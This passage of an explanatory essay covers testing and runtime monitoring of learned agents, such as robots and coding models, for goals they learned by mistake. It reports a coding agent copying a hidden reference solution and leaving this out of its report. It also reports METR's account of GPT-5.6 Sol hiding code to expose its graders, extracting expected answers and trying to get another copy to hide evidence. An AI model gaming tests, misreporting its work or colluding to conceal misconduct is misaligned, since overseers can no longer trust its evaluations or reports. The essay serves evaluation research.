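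In a later post, *When is misalignment just a bug*, Hollander treats goal misgeneralization as a gap in coverage. In his hypothetical example, a medical AI trains on cases in which doctors are usually present when patients are severely ill. It learns to be careful when a doctor is present, although its designers wanted it to be careful when the illness is severe. Testing it on severe cases without a doctor would show which rule it had learned. This approach addresses missing situations as well as missing checks, but Hollander concedes that it does not work on a system that always behaves well when it thinks someone is evaluating it.

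### Learn what normal looks like

Even a growing specification contains only what people have thought of so far. Some robotics researchers therefore build runtime monitors that don't need a list of possible failures. These monitors raise an alarm while a robot is working. The researchers collect a reference set of normal runs and calculate an anomaly score, which measures how much the robot's current observation, action or internal state differs from that set.

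Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues argue for this in *VLA-FAIL* (2026), using robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Training a detector on failures would require representative examples, which are costly and potentially dangerous to collect. They also want to catch failure modes that may still be unknown. Their monitor uses two scores, either of which can trigger the alarm. One measures how far the network's internal features are from those produced by its training data. The other compares successive movement plans where they overlap in time, since persistent disagreement suggests the robot is failing. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), Agia also monitors robots for inconsistent behaviour without using failure data.

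Unlike a test carried out beforehand, a runtime monitor can respond when someone swaps the shelves on the robot's hundredth day in the warehouse, even if no simulation included a swap. It could also catch an agent that behaves well only under test, if the change in behaviour is large enough to stand out from the reference runs. In principle, then, it can help in all three cases.

Seligmann and colleagues note that an unfamiliar situation may turn out fine and that some failures involve no obvious visual anomaly. The monitor also needs some information about the intended goal, which it gets indirectly from the runs chosen as normal. If all the warehouse examples end at a blue shelf, the examples do not distinguish the intended goal from the one the robot learned.

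### Let a judge recognize the outcome

Hollander describes spec bugs as obvious after discovery but impossible to list in advance. If he is right, a judge may be able to recognize failures that a specification's author could not have listed. Someone who sees the robot blocking the wheelchair can tell that something is wrong without having written a rule about stationary robots.

Agia combines this idea with the anomaly approach. One monitor checks for erratic behaviour, while a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, checks whether the robot is making progress on its task. The progress check is useful because a robot can move smoothly and consistently while getting no closer to what its user asked for. Seligmann and colleagues see such models as complementary to their own monitor, but too slow for the fast detection they want.

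People and models can also audit language-model agents by reading records of their work. *When is misalignment just a bug* describes a case from the system card, or safety report, for Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A coding agent found a reference solution in the project's history, recognized that the task was graded, copied the solution and did not mention it in its report to the user. A predicate that checked only whether the code worked could pass this run. A judge reading the whole record could object to the copying even if nobody had thought to forbid it.

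This answer mainly addresses bad outcomes that occur in the tests but are not scored. A judge cannot assess a situation that never arose, or find fault with a test in which the agent behaved well. Reading runs from actual use would help with both problems, though only after the agent has acted. The judge also has to know what the designers wanted, whether from an instruction, the label on a parcel or general knowledge. This is less demanding than defining every acceptable outcome in advance, but also less exact. Dalrymple and colleagues put human judges working from intuition at Level 1, one step above having no specification.

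### Look beyond behaviour

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that a finite test of behaviour cannot identify the goal behind that behaviour. Any test records a limited set of interactions, and many possible goals could lead to the same behaviour in all of them but different behaviour elsewhere. Passing the test shows only that the agent has one of these goals, and collecting more data from the same test does not show which one.

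The problem is worse if the agent has evaluation awareness, meaning that its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. The choice of test then affects the behaviour being measured, even if the agent is not deceptive. A delivery robot that reads labels only under the simulator's unusually clean lighting could have the same test record as one that reads them because it has worked out that people are watching.

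Santos-Grueiro therefore wants evidence other than the agent's inputs and outputs, such as its internal representations. Seligmann and colleagues already use such representations, but to measure unfamiliarity rather than to identify a goal. In the coding case, a judge who read only the transcript would not have had the evidence from Anthropic's interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. That evidence suggested that the agent's visible reasoning partly concealed how it was adapting to the grader.

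The argument is strongest for agents that behave well only under test, but it also applies when the tests contain no distinguishing situations. It matters less when a wrong delivery is plainly visible in the simulations and only needs scoring. Santos-Grueiro accepts that behavioural tests can still find violations and measure how an agent performs in the conditions tested. He also considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than to a superficial rule.

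### Where the answers part

The disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. Can the intended goal be written as a check? For the warehouse, comparing the label with the shelf is enough. For harmful advice, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule against advice that the AI system itself believes to be harmful. Verifying that rule would require a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, so a fuller specification might itself depend on internal evidence.

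2. Does pursuing the wrong goal look unusual? A skilled robot heading for the blue shelf may make perfectly consistent plans. The monitor of Seligmann and colleagues would then depend on the swapped shelves producing unfamiliar internal features.

3. Is a wrong outcome easier to recognize than to define? The blocked wheelchair suggests that it is. But Hollander also imagines a medical AI that prescribes needlessly expensive treatment and gives a clinically reasonable explanation. A judge who reads one such case might find nothing wrong with it.

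4. Can tests reach the distinguishing situations? With 20 features that each take two values, there are more than a million complete combinations but only 760 combinations of values for two features at a time. Covering all the pairs is feasible, but it will not expose the delivery robot unless shelf colour is on the list.

5. Does behaviour in those situations identify the goal? A robot that goes to the addressed shelf after a swap might still follow blue when nobody is testing it. Hollander suggests testing saved versions from earlier in training, on the grounds that an agent has to learn strategic deception gradually and a half-formed deceiver is easier to catch. This would work only if one of those versions gave itself away in a test.

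## Can the intended goal be written as a predicate?

The delivery robot's intended goal can be written as a predicate, because a tester only has to compare the label with the shelf. Engineers usually write such checks in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as distances and speeds. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes its parts. The smallest formula compares one quantity with a limit at one moment. "And", "or" and "not" combine these formulas, and temporal operators extend them over a run. "Always" requires a condition to hold at every moment, "eventually" at some moment, and "until" at least until another condition becomes true.

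### From a rule to a margin

Suppose the robot must always stay more than 0.5 m from obstacles and eventually come within 1 m of the addressed shelf. In one run, its smallest clearance $c$ is 1.2 m, and four successive readings of its distance $d$ from that shelf are 6, 4, 3 and 5 m. The robustness of each clause is a signed margin. For "always" it is the worst margin in the run, since a single violation breaks the rule. For "eventually" it is the best margin, since the robot only has to meet the condition once.

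$$\begin{aligned}\rho_{\text{clear}}&=\min_t\,(c_t-0.5)=1.2-0.5=+0.7\\ \rho_{\text{shelf}}&=\max_t\,(1-d_t)=1-3=-2\end{aligned}$$

The robot avoids obstacles with 0.7 m to spare, but it never gets closer than 3 m to the addressed shelf, and the limit is 1 m. When a rule requires both clauses, its robustness is the smaller of the two margins, 0.7 and −2, so the run fails with a robustness of −2. It would have passed if the rule had contained only the clearance clause.

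The extra shelf clause also gives a search something to optimize. A search that uses only clearances gains nothing by swapping the shelf colours. With the shelf clause, a swap might lower the robustness from +0.6, for a robot that stops 0.4 m from the right shelf, to −2. If the simulator can move the blue shelf gradually away from the addressed one, the robustness also falls gradually, and the search can follow that decrease.

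The combined number can also fail to reflect progress. A run with margins of 0.3 for clearance and 0.6 for the shelf scores 0.3, and cutting the shelf margin to 0.4 leaves the score unchanged. Corso and colleagues add that variables with large values can dominate robustness, and that a tester may not know the ranges needed to rescale them. One remedy in their survey is to compute a separate margin for each variable and let an algorithm choose which margin to lower next.

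To write the shelf clause, the tester had to know that the address matters, and the simulator had to record where the addressed shelf is. The tester did not have to know that the robot follows blue, which is an advantage because people who test a trained agent rarely know which wrong goal it might have learned. The simulator still has to include some swapped shelves, but the tester could get those by shuffling everything about the warehouse, without suspecting colour in particular.

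However, the clause only approximates a delivery. The robot might pass 0.8 m from the addressed shelf on its way to the blue one, which would satisfy the clause with a margin of +0.2. Requiring the robot to hold the parcel until it is near the addressed shelf would not help, because driving past satisfies that condition too. A better clause combines the operators "eventually" and "always" to require that the parcel is eventually always on the addressed shelf. In a finite run, this means the parcel is there from some moment until the end.

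Such gaps are easy to miss when reading a specification. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people sets of formulas for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid, and asked whether each set would keep the agent out of harm and let it complete its task. On average, participants were right 45 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. They tended to approve the sets, so they were more accurate on valid ones than on invalid ones. A rule that leaves out the shelf is an invalid specification of a delivery, and a reviewer with the same tendency might well approve it.

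### Ranked rules

Adding clauses works as long as the agent can satisfy them all at once, but on the road it often can't. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless Waymo car that swerved into the next lane when a scooter rider fell from the bike lane into its path. If a predicate joined "never hit anyone" and "always keep your lane" with "and", the car would fail it by swerving, just as it would by hitting the rider.

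A rulebook avoids this by ranking the rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea at nuTonomy, a maker of self-driving cars, and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a function that gives zero when the car complies fully and a larger number the more seriously it breaks the rule. The number might be the time the car spent above the speed limit or, for collisions, the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Some pairs of rules are deliberately left unranked, following the maxim "good specifications specify little", so that engineers can choose where nobody minds the outcome.

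Chang and colleagues collected 19 driving rules and turned their ranking into a single error value. A rule that outranks $m$ others has weight $2^m$, and a run's error is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. In their small example, four rules have weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1, and a run with a collision and too little clearance on the right has an error of 9. If every rule has its own rank, breaking one adds more to the error than breaking all the rules below it combined.

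Someone has to decide both the ranking and the measure. For keeping clear of other vehicles, Chang and colleagues normally use the largest shortfall in the run, but they also tried the sum of all the shortfalls. Suppose one car comes 1 m too close for a single time step, while another is 0.3 m too close for ten. The second car does better on the largest shortfall (0.3 m against 1 m), but the first does better on the sum (1 m against 3 m). Another measure, the area of the car that is off the road, stops growing once the whole car has left the road, so they added a term for how far the car is from the road.

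The paper reports that its 19 rules and their rankings agree well with people's preferences between driving trajectories in a public dataset. This agreement supports the rules included but is little evidence about any that are missing. The paper calls the collection the most extensive so far, but not exhaustive.

A ranked list of rules can include the purpose of the trip. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives "reach the goal" as an example of a rule, alongside keeping in lane and obeying the speed limit. But the goal's rank affects whether a tester notices that it was missed. A warehouse rulebook might rank people first, then obstacles, clear aisles and correct delivery, with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. An otherwise faultless run that ends at the wrong shelf would score 1, the lowest error above zero, so a tester who investigated only scores of 2 or more would miss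 it.

### Collisions that are nobody's fault, or the pedestrian's

A predicate can also mark too much. AST looks for the most probable collision, and at a crosswalk that may be a pedestrian walking into a car that has already stopped. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, therefore narrowed the failure set with a standard of good driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It defines safe distances between road users and the proper response once someone comes closer than that. The narrower set is

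$$E_{\text{RSS}}=\{\tau\in E:\ f_{\text{imp}}(\tau)>f_{\text{crit}}\}$$

where $f_{\text{imp}}$ is the share of time steps in which the car responded improperly, and the tester chooses the threshold $f_{\text{crit}}$.

They trained the search with and without this filter and sampled 1,000 sequences of disturbances. Without the filter, most of the collisions were not the car's fault. In one, a pedestrian walked into the side of a car that had slowed down and was keeping to its path. With the filter, every collision involved some improper driving, and in most of them the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

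Whether the car is to blame depends on the assumed numbers. For an obstacle at rest directly ahead, and with no reaction delay, the safe distance is $v^2/2b$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $b$ is its assumed deceleration when braking. At 11.2 m per second, this distance is 9.1 m if the car can brake at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, the value used in these tests, and 16 m if it can brake at only 0.4 times. A car that begins to brake 12 m from the obstacle has therefore behaved properly under the first assumption but not the second.

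*Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) takes a similar approach, training an attacker that drives another car. The attacker is rewarded for luring the tested car into a crash that the tested car is responsible for, and penalized for crashes that the attacker is responsible for.

These filters use detailed knowledge of what a good driver does, and so of the intended goal, but they apply it only to runs that already contain a crash. Since $E_{\text{RSS}}$ is a subset of $E$, its probability can't be higher than $P(E)$. A blame filter for the warehouse would discard collisions in which a person ran into a stationary robot, but it would never add a wrong delivery to the set of failures. The bonus that Corso, Du and colleagues tried in order to find more varied failures has the same limit, because the learner receives it only after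 reaching $E$.

### A second system as the standard

A reference system can sometimes replace part of the specification, as in the differential version of AST, which looks for failures that the reference avoids. Lee and colleagues put each system in its own copy of the simulator and feed both copies the same random seeds, so the two systems meet the same disturbances until their behaviour diverges. The learner's total reward is

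$$G=\big[R_E e_1-d_1(1-e_1)\big]-\big[R_E e_2-d_2(1-e_2)\big]+\sum_t\big(\log p_{1,t}+\log p_{2,t}\big)$$

Subscript 1 refers to the system under test and subscript 2 to the reference. The variable $e$ is 1 if the run ended in $E$ and 0 otherwise, $d$ is the miss distance, and $p$ is the probability of each disturbance. The learner does best when the tested system fails, the reference stays far from failure, and the disturbances are likely.

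Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for cases where ACAS X failed and its predecessor did not, and kept the ten best runs from each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 runs from ten encounters contained a near mid-air collision. When they searched for cases where only the predecessor failed, they found 39, from 22 encounters. Some of the 28 arose because ACAS X alerts pilots later, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. The designers have to weigh that trade-off, so a difference from a reference system is not always a fault.

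If $E$ contains only collisions, a differential search of the warehouse would still not check deliveries. A tester could instead mark every run in which the two robots deliver to different shelves. This requires no written definition of a correct delivery, but the reference robot has to deliver correctly. If it is an earlier model trained in the same warehouse, it probably goes to the blue shelf too, and the deliveries will match. A simple program that scans the label would be a better reference, but writing that program means writing down the goal in another form.

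### The world without the agent

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare an agent with no agent at all. Their baseline value $V^{\varnothing}$ is the value that the designers can expect if nobody deploys the agent. Falling below it means that the agent does harm, but a robot that knocks over a vase falls below it too, so a definition of catastrophe needs a scale. For this they use the orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$, the expected value of a course of events with no relation to what the designers want. Formally, it is independent of their preferences and follows the simplest possible probability distribution. Performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, if

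$$V\le V^{\varnothing}-\eta\,(V^{\varnothing}-V^{\perp})$$

In one example, a player of the building game Minecraft has spent a long time building a city and may now bring in an AI assistant. Without the assistant the city keeps improving, and the value it reaches is the baseline value. A world with a random block in every cell has no parks or buildings, and its value is close to the orthogonal value. That world is still far better than the worst case, a city that an enemy has designed to horrify the player. In a simpler example on a grid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

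The baseline value provides the threshold missing from Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, since a score below it is meaningfully low. But both reference values are averages of the designers' true reward function, so nobody can calculate them without a way to score the intended goal.

The definition also concerns average performance, so it does not classify individual runs. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1, an undelivered parcel is worth 0, and a parcel on the wrong shelf is worth −2 because somebody has to hunt for it. If we ignore collisions, the robot that follows blue scores $0.95\times1-0.05\times2=0.85$ on average. This is well above the baseline of 0, so the robot is useful by this measure. It falls below the baseline only in the warehouses with swapped shelves, where its average is −2.

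### Would a complete predicate be a complete goal?

All these methods require the user to specify part of the intended goal, which invites an objection. A complete predicate would mark every unacceptable run and no others, so that $E=B$, and would therefore be a complete statement of what the designers want. Designers who could write one would hardly need a test to discover what they had left out. If they can't, every predicate they write has gaps, and a low failure rate never rules out an unintended goal.

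The objection is right about the equivalence, but testing would still be useful if the goal were stated completely. CoinRun's designers wrote down the goal, and the agent still learned to run to the right. The useful predicate in that game applies the training reward to levels where the coin has moved. The warehouse is similar. Marklund and colleagues go further and assume that people could in principle specify all their preferences if they had enough time. They use "specification uncertainty" for the doubt that remains because nobody has done so.

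A test also doesn't need a full statement of the intended goal. To expose the robot, the predicate only has to mark some of the runs in which it goes to the wrong shelf, and the shelf clause does this without covering noise, courtesy or energy use. Completeness matters only for the opposite conclusion, that an agent with few marked runs has few unacceptable ones. Each new clause can move some probability from $P(B\cap E^c)$ to $P(E)$, but it doesn't show how much remains in $P(B\cap E^c)$.

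Writing a predicate is easier than writing a goal for an agent to learn, because a predicate only has to return yes or no. Two correct deliveries that take 40 and 50 seconds can both pass, whereas an agent in training may need a score that shows which is better and by how much. Many scoring functions are compatible with the same predicate, and the tester doesn't have to choose between them.

A test can be slow. The CoinRun agents played at least 200,000 levels in training. At one minute per level, a person would need 139 days without a break to check them all, but less than 17 hours to check 1,000 test levels.

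The tester also has hindsight. A robot has to infer the right shelf from its camera before it arrives, while the tester can look it up in the simulator's records after the run is over. For other tasks, the tester might wait weeks to find out whether a repair held or a patient recovered.

The most important difference is that the agent does not train on the test. The flawed clause described earlier passes any robot that comes within 1 m of the addressed shelf. If the route to the blue shelf goes past the addressed one in a tenth of the swapped warehouses, the clause misses a tenth of the wrong deliveries and catches the rest, so the tester will still notice that the robot delivers to the wrong shelf. If engineers used the same clause as a training reward, a robot could learn to drive past the addressed shelf every time before delivering to the blue one, and the clause would then catch none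 of the wrong deliveries.

### Omissions, conflicts and agents that optimize for the test

These advantages don't help with side effects that nobody listed. If the robot pushes other parcels onto the floor to reach the right shelf, a slow check with full hindsight will still pass the run unless it includes a clause about other parcels. Some researchers have tried to write one general clause for all side effects. Marklund and colleagues explain that these methods typically penalize an agent for making the world differ from how it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

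Such a clause could catch the fallen parcels even if nobody had thought of them. But a correct delivery changes the world about as much as a wrong one, since each moves one parcel from the loading bay to a shelf. The tester therefore has to exempt the intended change, and describing that change means referring to the label again. Alternatively, the tester could give a judge the task in ordinary words and rely on the judge to notice anything the description leaves out.

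When the clauses of a goal conflict, even a yes-or-no verdict is hard to give. Chang and colleagues mention a Tesla that drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, putting its passengers' comfort ahead of staying on the correct side of the road. Whether that was acceptable may depend on how deep the puddle was and whether anyone was coming. A rulebook can rank the two rules, but the verdict also depends on what else the car could have done, which a record of the run doesn't show. The tester would have to work out the best available alternative and compare the run with it, as some searches do by using regret as their target.

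Censi and colleagues show how much can depend on a ranking once a machine acts on it. They rank collisions that are the car's fault as worse than collisions that someone else causes. In simulation, this ranking changed the path the car chose when it could not avoid a collision. In one of their examples, the car hits an object in its own lane rather than swerve into an oncoming vehicle. If a tester used the same distinction only to sort crash reports, an error in it would matter much less.

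The last weakness appears when people use the test to improve the agent. Choosing between agents by their test results can have the same effect as training on the test directly. Suppose engineers build 100 robots. Five read labels, 90 go to the wrong shelf and fail the flawed clause, and five go to the wrong shelf but happen to come close enough to the right one to satisfy the clause. The clause classifies 95 of the 100 robots correctly. But if the engineers keep only the robots that pass, they keep ten, and half of those have the wrong goal. Adding a clause for each loophole they discover helps, but every round of selection still favours robots that pass through loopholes nobody has found.

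### GPT-5.6 Sol

An agent can also look for loopholes during the test. In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported a case that made its main measurement almost impossible to interpret. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

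Each task in METR's (2026) tests needs a rule for success, and GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to satisfy the rule without doing the work. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some intermediate submissions, the model hid code that revealed information about the tests that would grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up.

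If METR counts the detected cheating as failure, as it usually does, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). If it counts the cheating as success, the time horizon is over 270 hours, about 24 times as long. Leaving out those attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several informative long tasks then have no data. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Part of the problem is the shortage of long tasks. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

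All three calculations use the same runs and differ only in the predicate. Even the strictest calculation depends on METR noticing the cheating, since an undetected cheat counts as a success in all three. The result also does not establish why the model cheated. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often the model cheats, and it does not claim that OpenAI trained the model on tests like these.

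METR nevertheless found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and this reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. OpenAI had also shared incidents from its own use of the model, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

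If later models show much less of this behaviour, METR could become more worried, because the models may have learned to evade detection. METR thinks evaluators cannot check for this in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

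## Does competent pursuit of an unintended goal look unusual?

An anomaly score needs only a reference set of successful runs, so it might catch failures that the author of a predicate overlooked. It suits failures such as jerking, stalling or dropping things. But the delivery robot drives to the blue shelf as smoothly after a swap as it did in training, so the score could detect this failure only if something other than the driving looked unusual.

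### What the scores measure

Some scores measure how unfamiliar a situation is. They can use the camera image or the network's internal features, which are the numbers it computes on the way from image to action. Seligmann and colleagues use the features just before the last layer. They run the training data through the network once and record the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the features. The score of a new feature vector $x$ is its squared Mahalanobis distance:

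$$d^2(x)=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

The covariance describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. A deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score if the feature has a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 if the standard deviation is 10. The network predicts a series of movements, so Seligmann and colleagues calculate a distance for each position in the series and keep the largest.

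The Mahalanobis distance can also detect a new combination of familiar values. Suppose the delivery robot's network had only two features, one for which side of the aisle the addressed shelf is on and one for which side the blue shelf is on, each −1 for left and +1 for right. In training the two always agree. If we add 0.01 to each variance, as is commonly done to keep the covariance matrix invertible, an ordinary warehouse scores about 1 and a warehouse with swapped shelves scores 200. But if the network had only the feature for the blue shelf, both would score about 1.

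Other methods measure unfamiliarity without a covariance matrix. Deep-SVDD trains a separate network to map normal observations into the smallest possible sphere, then scores each new observation by its distance from the centre. Random network distillation uses only normal data to train one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. A large imitation error suggests that the input is unlike anything in that data.

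Other scores measure how undecided the agent is. A CoinRun agent assigns a probability to each action, and the score can be the highest of these probabilities or their entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$. With four actions, an agent that puts 97 per cent on one and 1 per cent on each of the others has an entropy of 0.17. If all four are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. For a robot arm whose movements vary continuously, researchers can sample several plans for the same observation and measure their spread. This may mislead when there are two good ways round an obstacle, because the plans will differ even though nothing is wrong.

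The last family compares successive plans. Many robots plan $h$ steps ahead, carry out the first $k$ and then plan again, so two consecutive plans overlap for $h-k$ steps. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, draw a batch of plans each time and calculate a statistical distance $\hat D$ between the two batches over the overlap. They add up the distances as the run goes on:

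$$\eta_t=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\hat D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big),\qquad t=jk$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the older distribution of plans for the shared steps and $\tilde\pi$ is the newer one. Adding up the differences between them over a run detects a robot that jitters slightly throughout as well as one that changes its plan too often. Seligmann and colleagues use a version that needs less computation because it compares a single plan each time. They divide the disagreement by how far the arm is moving, because a one-centimetre mismatch matters more in a slow, precise movement. They then smooth the result so that only persistent disagreement raises the score.

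### Setting the threshold

To turn a score into an alarm, someone has to choose a threshold. The usual method needs only successful runs. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, take the highest score that each of $N$ successful runs reached, sort these scores from low to high, and put the threshold at number

$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

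where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate they are willing to accept. With 50 runs and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is the 49th score. Now suppose another successful run takes place under the same conditions. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the threshold only in the top two, so the probability of a false alarm is $2/51$, or 3.9 per cent.

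This argument, known as conformal prediction, makes no assumption about what the score measures, so it gives no guarantee against missed failures. Random scores with a threshold set the same way would have the same false alarm rate and miss about 96 per cent of failures. Agia, Sinha and colleagues note that a guarantee of detecting failures would also require failed runs for calibration. Nobody can supply those runs for an unintended goal they haven't thought of.

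The guarantee also requires the new run to come from the same conditions as the calibration runs, so, as Lee and Har point out, it doesn't cover the shifted conditions in which they test their monitor. It is also weaker when there are few calibration runs. Agia, Sinha and colleagues had only ten successful calibration runs for a real robot that pushes a chair. With ten runs, even a threshold set at the highest calibration score can only guarantee a false alarm rate of at most one in eleven.

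### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested anomaly scores on the standard case of goal misgeneralization, the CoinRun agent that runs past a moved coin. They trained a second agent, with the coin in random places, to supervise the first. Whenever the first agent's anomaly score crossed a threshold, the supervisor chose the next action. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels, and a run earned 10 points if the agent reached the coin and nothing otherwise.

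Five of the scores came from the agent's action probabilities: the highest probability, the probability of the action the agent sampled, the raw network outputs behind each of these two, and the entropy. The other two came from Deep-SVDD, one applied to the raw image and the other to the features in the agent's second-to-last layer. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds at percentiles of the values recorded in the original levels. At the 20th percentile of the highest probability, for example, the agent asked for help in about 20 per cent of its time steps. This let them compare the methods at equal amounts of help.

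The agent did better with any of the five action-based scores than without help, even when it asked for help very rarely, and the scores did not differ significantly from one another. The agent asked most often at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Of the two observation-based scores, the one that used the agent's features clearly beat the action-based scores, while the one that used raw images barely beat them, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels.

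Trinh and colleagues then tried an agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step. It significantly outperformed the action-based scores and did about as well as the observation-based ones. They suspect random requests spread the help over the whole level, so the supervisor could steer the agent towards the coin before the agent passed it. The Deep-SVDD score on the agent's features also produced requests throughout the level, but they found no correlation between those requests and the appearance of the coin.

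The comparison with random requests changes how the earlier results should be read, because an agent that receives expert moves will collect more coins whether or not its requests have anything to do with coins. A monitor may therefore improve performance without detecting anything relevant to the goal, and readers can't rule this out if a study omits the random comparison.

An alarm at the wall comes too late for a supervisor. It could still help a tester who only wants to know which runs went wrong, because in training the agent hardly ever reached the wall without the level ending. There would be no such clue with the delivery robot if a run ends when it puts down the parcel, because a wrong delivery would end the same way as a correct one.

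### A coin missing from the features

To find out why the coin did not register as an anomaly, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs directly on the levels with moved coins. At every step, each program chose between the first agent's action and the supervisor's, and it learned from the reward. One program received the raw image and the other received the first agent's features. Nobody could use these programs as monitors in practice, because a monitor must work in conditions it was not trained on. But their performance indicates how much useful information each kind of input contains.

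Both programs did far better than every other method, and better than the supervisor alone. The program that used the raw image requested help in 11.4 per cent of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that used the agent's features requested help in 6.1 per cent of steps when a coin was present and 13.4 per cent when it was absent. It tended to request help near ledges, where the agent might jump over a coin. Many coins lay on ledges, so the program could do well without any information about the coin itself.

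Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, because the features may contain a faint trace of the coin that the program never needed when ledges were such a good guide. A more direct check would be to train a classifier to tell from the features whether a coin is visible. Still, the inference fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that their own agents' predictions of reward did not noticeably depend on whether a coin was on the screen.

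Training removed the coin from the features even though the coin was the only source of reward. In the original levels, the coin always lay next to the wall, so seeing it gave the agent no additional information once it had seen the wall. The regularity that allowed the agent to learn the wrong goal may therefore also have removed the information that a monitor would need. In the two-feature example, this is the network that has a feature for the blue shelf and none for the address.

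It is uncertain how far this carries over to other agents. The CoinRun agents learned everything from the game, but a robot built on a model already trained on images and text may well have features for the words on a label, even if its movements don't depend on them.

### Robots that are consistently wrong

Agia, Sinha and colleagues tested their plan-consistency score on robots that learn from human demonstrations. They expected the score to miss some failures, such as a robot confidently placing an object in the wrong location. Their monitor, Sentinel, therefore combines the score with a vision-language model, and either can raise the alarm. The model receives a description of the task, a video of the run so far, the time elapsed and the time limit, and classifies the run as failing or not.

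The consistency score worked very well when the robots behaved erratically. In a simulated task where two robots close a box, it detected 99 per cent of failures, with false alarms in 6 per cent of successful runs. It detected only 44 per cent of failures after the researchers changed the scenes in ways that mostly led to consistent failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93 per cent but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. In the test with a real robot and a chair, the consistency score detected eight of ten failures and the combination detected all ten, each with one false alarm in ten successful runs.

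So more than half of the detections in the consistent failures depended on a component that was given the goal in words. For the delivery robot, the description could be "put the parcel on the shelf named on its label", which contains the same information as a predicate about the address. A vision-language model might not apply such a description reliably, however.

The 44 per cent should not be read as the detection rate for unintended goals. The consistent failures included robots that stalled or drifted away from their work, which few people would call competent. A robot that competently delivers to the wrong shelf could easily produce plans as consistent as those of a successful run, and the score would then flag it no more often than it flags successes.

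Scores based on unfamiliarity made the opposite error. Agia, Sinha and colleagues changed the size and shape of the box beyond anything in the demonstrations, and the robots still succeeded in 41 per cent of runs. Three scores that compared features of the scene with the reference runs flagged every run, including the successes. One of them, which used the robot's own features, flagged runs after 1.6 seconds on average, while the consistency score took almost 15 seconds. At that speed, it must have been reacting to the unfamiliar box rather than to anything the robots did with it. In a different task, pushing a T-shaped block, a similar score performed strongly because the unfamiliar scenes happened to be the ones in which the robot failed.

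Agia repeats these results in his thesis with the same figures. He does not add a guarantee that failures will be detected, and he acknowledges that erratic behaviour and lack of progress may not cover every kind of failure.

### What the monitors of 2026 still miss

Both studies date from 2024, and robots and monitors have changed since. Seligmann and colleagues combined the Mahalanobis distance with plan disagreement and tested the pair on two current vision-language-action models in six real tasks. The combination adds only one to three milliseconds to each planning step. Its accuracy varied a good deal. On a scale where 1 means some threshold catches every failure without a false alarm, it scored 1.00 for one model in a kitchen task and 0.63 for the other in a task with cups.

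Plan disagreement worked well for detecting jerky movements, while the Mahalanobis distance tended to do better when a robot endlessly retried the same action or fell back on default actions that didn't fit the scene. Driving to the blue shelf regardless of the label is arguably a default action, so this is mildly encouraging. But Seligmann and colleagues warn that their monitor can miss failures that are consistent in both features and actions. One of their examples is a robot that ignores a language instruction, which is much like ignoring an address on a label.

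#### Anomalies that matter to the task

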